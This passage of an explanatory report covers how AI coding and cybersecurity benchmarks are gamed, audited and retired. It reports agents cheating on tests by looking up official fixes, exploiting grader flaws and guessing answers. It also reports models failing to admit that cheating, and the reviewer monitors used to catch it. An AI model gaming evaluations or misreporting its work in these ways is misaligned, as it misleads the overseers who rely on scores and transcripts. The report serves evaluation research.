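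These averages hide differences between models. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks without a real repair, while the other four models had passed none that way. Those five passes add about one percentage point to o4-mini's score, enough to matter in a close ranking. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded.

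Unlike contamination in training, looking up answers during a test can happen even when the items are newer than the model. NIST cites a Scale AI finding that blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. The effect on a whole test depends on how many of its answers are online and how often agents find them.

Agents also look up answers to tasks they could have solved anyway. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 searched the project's history in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts, but its reported score of 81.4% fell only about 5 points, to 76.2%, after correction. The share of runs that involved cheating is therefore a poor estimate of how much cheating raised the score.

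*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how far gaming alone could raise a score. They built an agent that looked for weaknesses in eight well-known tests. Without solving any of the tasks, it scored 100% on five tests, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of computer use).

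Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the audit to ten tests in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They found 219 flaws and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the tests. The flaws included answers stored where the agent could access them and graders that relied on results the agent could alter. On four tests without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%.

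The audit shows what a determined attacker could do, but it doesn't mean published scores are false. CAISI's much lower rates come from models trying to complete ordinary tests. The gap between the audit's rates and CAISI's could shrink as models get better at finding weaknesses, so it is worth repairing a test before release.

Repairing a benchmark may not be enough to stop gaming. The AI developer Poolside fixed a leak of reference solutions in its copy of a coding benchmark, then found several other kinds of gaming. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that patching the benchmark couldn't prevent the most deeply hidden of them, and that other popular models did similar things.

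Grading programs can also wrongly fail an agent. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes a test that marks correct actions as wrong because the program looks for a page element that the website no longer has. An evaluator who checks only the passes would miss such errors.

### How to count a run that cheated

Once an evaluator has found cheating, the score depends on how the evaluator counts those runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, fails 25 and passes 15 by cheating. Its score is 60% if the cheated runs count as failures, 75% if they count as successes, and 71% if the evaluator discards them.

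When an agent cheats on some tasks, counting those tasks as failures enforces the rules but may understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for abilities it hasn't shown. Discarding them is fair only if the agent was as likely to cheat on easy tasks as on hard ones. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining tasks are easier than the original test.

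The choice made a very large difference in June 2026, when METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

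| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimates vary so much because the horizon depends heavily on a small number of long tasks, and discarding the cheated runs left several of these with no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three.

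Based on other evidence, including the long-term trend and further test results from OpenAI, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Reading the transcripts

These corrections all depend on somebody noticing the cheating, usually by reading the transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did during a test. Long tasks produce too much text for people to read in full, so evaluators have language models search it first.

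CAISI gives its reviewer models the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. According to NIST, each model rates its confidence in a suspected case from 1 to 10, and the tool reports cases whose ratings average at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI published. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers missed. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable, and clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms.

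Human checking of flagged runs is essential when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs passed by cheating, and a reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 9 real cases and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. An evaluator who automatically failed every flagged run could distort the score more than the cheating did.

Missed cases are harder to measure. People can read a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer didn't flag, but finding no cheating in 300 of them is compatible with a rate of 1%. That is higher than the rates CAISI detected on Cybench and SWE-bench, averaged across all models. Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found cheating detectors unreliable, including one that tested them under controlled conditions.

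The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar monitor on its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined had attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). People also review the transcripts for AISI's published results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these attempts inflated those results.

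AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by testing it on cases that people had found. This probably underestimates the misses, because cheating that people have spotted is likely to be easier for a monitor to spot too. AISI therefore describes its rates as lower bounds.

More capable models didn't consistently cheat more in AISI's tests. NIST cites a study in which they did cheat more, on coding tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, and some models cheated in most cases. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a model that can't solve an ordinary problem has more reason to look for a shortcut than one that can, and no model can solve an impossible task honestly.

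Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading the transcript. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by restricting internet access, keeping some unit tests hidden and stating the rules clearly. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits its cybersecurity tests to approved sites. Such changes make new scores more trustworthy but, like any change to the harness, also make them harder to compare with old ones.

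A better transcript reviewer creates a similar problem, because it lowers the newest system's score by catching cheating that would have been missed a year earlier. If the evaluator has kept the old transcripts, the new reviewer can check those too. After outsiders learned that agents could find solutions in the project history, the public archive of SWE-bench runs let them check earlier runs for this and work out how much it had affected scores already on the leaderboard.

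## Telling the causes apart and deciding when to replace the set

To find out why a score rose, an evaluator needs to take several measurements in each round of testing. The evaluator runs the new model on the frozen set and on a matched fresh set, and has the current judge rescore the anchors. People label a random sample of the new model's outputs and relabel some old outputs without knowing how old they are.

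### Matching patterns to causes

| What has changed | Frozen set | Fresh set | Judge on anchors | Judge–human agreement on new outputs | Old outputs relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more able | Up | Up about as much | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| The model saw the items, or its developers overfitted to them | Up | Steady, or up by less | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| The model has learned to fool the judge | Up | Up | Steady | Down | Steady |
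| The judge is more lenient | Up | Up | More accepted | Usually down | Steady |
| People are stricter | Steady | Steady | Steady | Usually down | Fewer accepted |
| The new model had a better harness | Up | Up | Steady | Steady | Steady |

"Steady" means any change is within the margin of error. Agreement with a judge that has become more lenient usually falls, but it can rise if the judge used to be too strict.

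It is best to read the columns from right to left. If people have changed their standard, agreement may fall even though the judge and the model have not changed. If the judge has changed, the evaluator has to regrade the old answers with the new judge before comparing scores on either test set.

### Four rounds of an invented test

Suppose a test has 2,000 frozen items and adds 2,000 fresh ones in each round. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The anchors are 400 stored answers from the start of the series, and people relabel them in every round. They also label 400 of the new model's answers to fresh items.

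| Round | Frozen set | Fresh set | Judge on anchors | Agreement on new outputs | Old outputs people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 65% | 65% | 89% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 65% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 77% | 71% | 65% | 90% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 77% | 73% | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 83% | 79% | 65% | 82% | 59% |

In round 1, the scores on both sets rise by 6 points and nothing else moves beyond chance. The model has probably improved.

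In round 2, the frozen score rises by another 6 points while the fresh score stays at 71%. The five measurements can't distinguish leaked items from repeated testing by the developer, so the evaluator asks the developer to search its training data. The search finds 500 of the 2,000 frozen items. The new model gets all 500 right, and its predecessor got 340. On the other 1,500 items the two models do equally well, so contamination explains the whole gain. (The 160 extra correct answers add only 120 passes, or 6 points, because the judge would have accepted some wrong answers anyway.)

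Both scores rise again in round 3, as they would if the model had improved. But the judge now accepts 73% of the anchors, up 8 points, because its provider has updated it and it accepts 40% of wrong answers instead of 20%. It is safer to regrade the stored answers from round 2 with the updated judge than to subtract those 8 points from the new score. The regraded answers score 82%, the same as the new ones, so the model has not improved. Subtraction would give 74% and make the model look worse than its predecessor, because the anchors contain more wrong answers than the new outputs do and the judge's leniency raises their score more.

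For round 4, the evaluator goes back to the earlier version of the judge, and the anchors return to 65%. Round 4 should now be compared with round 2, which used the same judge. The frozen score is 6 points higher and the fresh score 8 points higher, but the judge's agreement with people has fallen from 90% to 82%. People reject 128 of the 400 answers they label, as they did in round 2, but the judge now accepts 58 of the rejected answers, up from 26. The higher scores are therefore not evidence of greater ability, because the model gives as many wrong answers as before and the judge accepts more of them.

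Over the series, the frozen score rose by 18 points. The share of fresh answers that people accepted rose from 60% to 68%, and all of that increase came in round 1.

Even that gain is open to doubt, because several other causes would have produced the same five readings in round 1. The developer may have trained the model on thousands of questions in the same format. The model may have had more time or a better tool than its predecessor. The fresh items may have leaked along with the frozen ones, or the model's wrong answers may have become convincing enough to fool people as well as the judge.

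The evaluator cannot resolve this case from the table and needs to test the same ability in another format, run the old model in the new harness, use items written after the new model was finished, and have experts check answers against sources. No pattern is unique to greater ability, so evaluators infer it by ruling out the other explanations, and they rarely have the time or money to rule out all of them.

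### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented decision to abandon a frozen set concerns SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. SWE-bench dates from 2023 and uses resolved problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

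Some of those tests rejected good patches, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable measure. Companies quoted scores on it in their product launches for the next 18 months. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it and urged other model developers to do the same.

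OpenAI's first reason for looking into the test was that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A slowdown near the top of a scale may mean that the remaining tasks are faulty or just that they are hard, so it justified an audit but did not by itself show that the tasks were faulty.

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and a second team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct patch need not have. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In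 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

This is strong evidence that faulty tasks caused many of the failures on the test. In 2024, three reviewers checked each task and missed all these faults, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. But the 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark, but the audit shows only that at least 16.4% of all tasks (82 of 500) are faulty. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Those tasks are therefore the most likely to have the opposite fault, tests that accept bad patches.

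If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Four months later, according to Agentpedia, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which means the model must have passed at least 59 of the 82. The score alone can't show whether the model had memorized the fixes or guessed the missing details from each project's conventions, as a skilled programmer sometimes can.

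OpenAI's evidence on this point began with its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that isn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1, so the model passed using knowledge of a later version. It could have picked this up from ordinary documentation without seeing the task, but the effect on the score is the same. Even if all 31 passes depended on such knowledge, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI didn't report how many earlier models had passed the same tasks.

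OpenAI then built an automated probe to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised fixes. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it had memorised. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

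The published examples vary in strength as evidence of exposure. Gemini received only a task's identification number and returned the description and the corrected line of code, which is hard to explain without exposure. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix almost exactly, but its prompt had included the title of the problem report, which states that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Most programmers would write a similar fix after reading that. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They had been in the public source code of Astropy, an astronomy library, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix.

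The probe makes it very likely that the models had seen some of the tasks or fixes. It doesn't show how many, or how much this raised any model's score, because OpenAI published neither counts per model nor results on matched tasks too new for the models to have seen. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on the test "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". That may be true, but results on those newer tasks would have been the direct way to test it. The faulty tasks are a stronger reason to retire the test.

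### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder set from Scale AI that covers several programming languages. Scale AI tried to keep the 731 public tasks out of training data by taking them from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products. When OpenAI ran its probe on this set, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

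Outsiders objected within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task had tests that a correct patch would fail, because they came from a version of the project in which the feature was broken. A commenter who later audited the whole public set judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

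OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise came from the harness. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Scale AI limited each attempt to 50 turns and capped its cost. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the official leaderboard, lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high reasoning effort, 250 turns and no cost cap, so roughly a third of the 57-point rise could have come from settings alone. The 80.3% is Anthropic's reported result from its own tests of Mythos 5, while the best score on the leaderboard is 61.5%.

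The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The model scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The scoring rules also changed during the period when Scale AI removed some outdated or unintended unit tests in February 2026, according to its *SWE-Bench Pro*.

Another part of the rise came from agents that looked up the official fix, as some had done on SWE-bench Verified. CAIS found agents searching the project's history, or GitHub itself, and had to close both routes before it could trust its results. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that an audit by the data company Datacurve found the same behaviour in Claude models. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog that relays a summary of research by the software company Cursor, reports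 that Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1 when these routes were closed. These figures are third-hand and need confirmation, but a difference of that size would reorder most leaderboards.

Scale AI also has 276 private tasks drawn from startups' code, which are close to a fresh set. At launch, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale AI took the drops as a sign that private code measures generalisation more realistically. Chance could explain Claude's drop, though not GPT-5's. But commercial code may be harder, and without a comparable model that could not have seen the public tasks, the drop is weak evidence of exposure.

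In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

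This audit showed that the scores were wrong in both directions. Many tests were too strict, as in the earlier set, but in 9.4% of all tasks the engineers named tests that let incomplete patches pass as the main fault. The agents had put that figure at 4.1%. Nobody could tell from a model's total score whether it was too high or too low overall.

The 30% estimate is still uncertain. OpenAI describes no review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and any faults in those would raise the figure. "Not broken" was the engineers' most common verdict on none of the 286 flagged tasks. Either the filter was extremely accurate or the engineers found faults because they expected to, and OpenAI could have tested which by mixing in some unflagged tasks. "Broken" also can't mean "impossible to pass", because no model could then have scored above 66% with 249 tasks judged broken by the engineers.

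### An auditor with models in the race

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, competed on it and then decided it was no longer fit for use. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, so OpenAI may have had an interest in discrediting it. That interest was clearer with SWE-bench Pro. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, and Mythos 5 had extended Anthropic's lead by the time OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark.

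There are still good reasons to believe the main findings. OpenAI listed its own model among the contaminated ones, and outsiders had reported similar faults in Pro months before. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped Pro in June because agents could copy the fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anthropic has also acknowledged signs of memorisation on both tests. It said that Opus 4.7 kept its lead over its predecessor when the suspect tasks were excluded, but did not name those tasks or give the resulting score.

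OpenAI published its conclusions for both tests without the verdict on each task. This omission is harder to defend, and Ganhotra (2026) objects to it in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. With a list of the 249 tasks, anyone who had item-by-item results could have recalculated every model's score on the other 482 and checked whether the ranking changed. Competitors could also have disputed individual verdicts. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with such an audit trail, as should companies' internal benchmarks.

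### Correct, refresh, link or retire

An evaluator who finds that a set has gone wrong can correct it, replace some of its items, build a new set and link it to the old one, or retire it.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice between correcting a set and retiring it on the kind of fault. Maintainers can correct a limited number of wrong labels, remove leaked items or rebalance a set in which one answer is too common. They should usually retire the whole set if the task no longer matters or the test rests on an assumption that no longer holds. By this standard, the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified justified a corrected version with up to 418 tasks. Correction would not have dealt with the contamination, because nobody knew which of the remaining tasks the models had memorised.

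Replacing only part of a set at a time refreshes it without ending the series. A maintainer might swap a quarter of the items every six months, so that no item stays in use for more than two years and consecutive versions share three-quarters of their items. Scores on consecutive versions still aren't directly comparable, because the new items may be harder than the ones they replaced.

Linking solves this problem by using the shared items as a common yardstick. The methods come from educational testing, where candidates sit different versions of an exam and need comparable marks. Many of them use item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. In the simplest version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

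P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In the simplest version of item response theory, a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. More elaborate versions add a number for how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so comparing results from two separate sets requires a common zero point, which items that appear in both sets provide.

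Suppose all the old items have a difficulty of 0, and model C gets 80% of the shared old items right and 60% of the new ones. Its ability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its score on the new items puts its ability ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above their difficulty, so their difficulty is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. A later model that takes only the new items and scores 70% has an ability of 0.98 + 0.85 = 1.83, and would have scored about 86% on the old set.

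This works only if the shared items haven't leaked. Suppose C had memorised some of them and would otherwise have scored 70%. Its true ability is then 0.85, the new items have a difficulty of only 0.44, and the later model's 70% converts to 78% on the old set, not 86%. C's contamination therefore adds 8 points to the converted score of a model that may never have seen a leaked item. Using many models to set the scale reduces this error if only a few of them are contaminated.

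The maintainer can also check whether some shared items have become much easier relative to the others, and drop those. This check fails if all the shared items leaked to the same extent, because their relative difficulty stays the same. The best shared items are therefore private ones that evaluators run rarely. SWE-bench Verified and Pro have no tasks in common, so their scores can be linked only through models evaluated on both, and those models had probably seen part of Verified.

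When no correction or link is possible, the remaining option is to retire the set, and it is easier to do this fairly if the maintainers set the criteria in advance. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds: saturation, contamination, unbalanced labels, too many wrong labels, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and a change in what the task or its labels mean. They set no numerical thresholds, and they recommend a retirement plan from the day a benchmark is created. For the invented test with 2,000 items in each set, a plan might read:

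- Issue a corrected version if an audit of a random sample finds that more than 2% of the labels are wrong.
- Replace any item that turns up in a developer's training data or that a model can recite.
- Retire the set if the gap between frozen and fresh scores grows by more than 5 points for models from two different developers.
- Suspend rankings of the leading models if the share of faulty items exceeds half of the best model's failure rate.

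The thresholds are judgment calls, but the last one could have prompted an earlier decision about SWE-bench Verified. With 16.4% of the tasks faulty, the rule would have applied once a model failed fewer than 32.8% of all tasks, or scored above about 67%. OpenAI announced its decision when the best score was 80.9%. However, the rule depends on a good estimate of the share of faulty tasks. With Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%, it would not have applied until the best model scored between 80% and 90%.

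A replacement needs the same scrutiny as the set it replaces. Artificial Analysis switched from SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch, and the tests check what the program does instead of how the patch is written. That avoids the main faults of both SWE-bench sets, but 113 tasks are too few to rank models that are close together. DeepSWE also didn't stay in the index for long. Version 2.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, contains neither DeepSWE nor either of the SWE-bench sets. Readers can at least tell from the version number that its scores shouldn't be compared with those from June.

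Retirement doesn't stop people from quoting a benchmark. Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified scores in June 2026, and SWE-bench still presents the leaderboard. San Joaquin and colleagues note that AI companies have little reason to give up a test on which their models look good, and that a benchmark's makers may want to protect their reputations. They therefore suggest letting government agencies or industry panels declare a benchmark retired, with a right of appeal for its developers. The retirement notice should explain how to interpret past scores, and the data should remain available for research so that others can rerun old models and check the decision.
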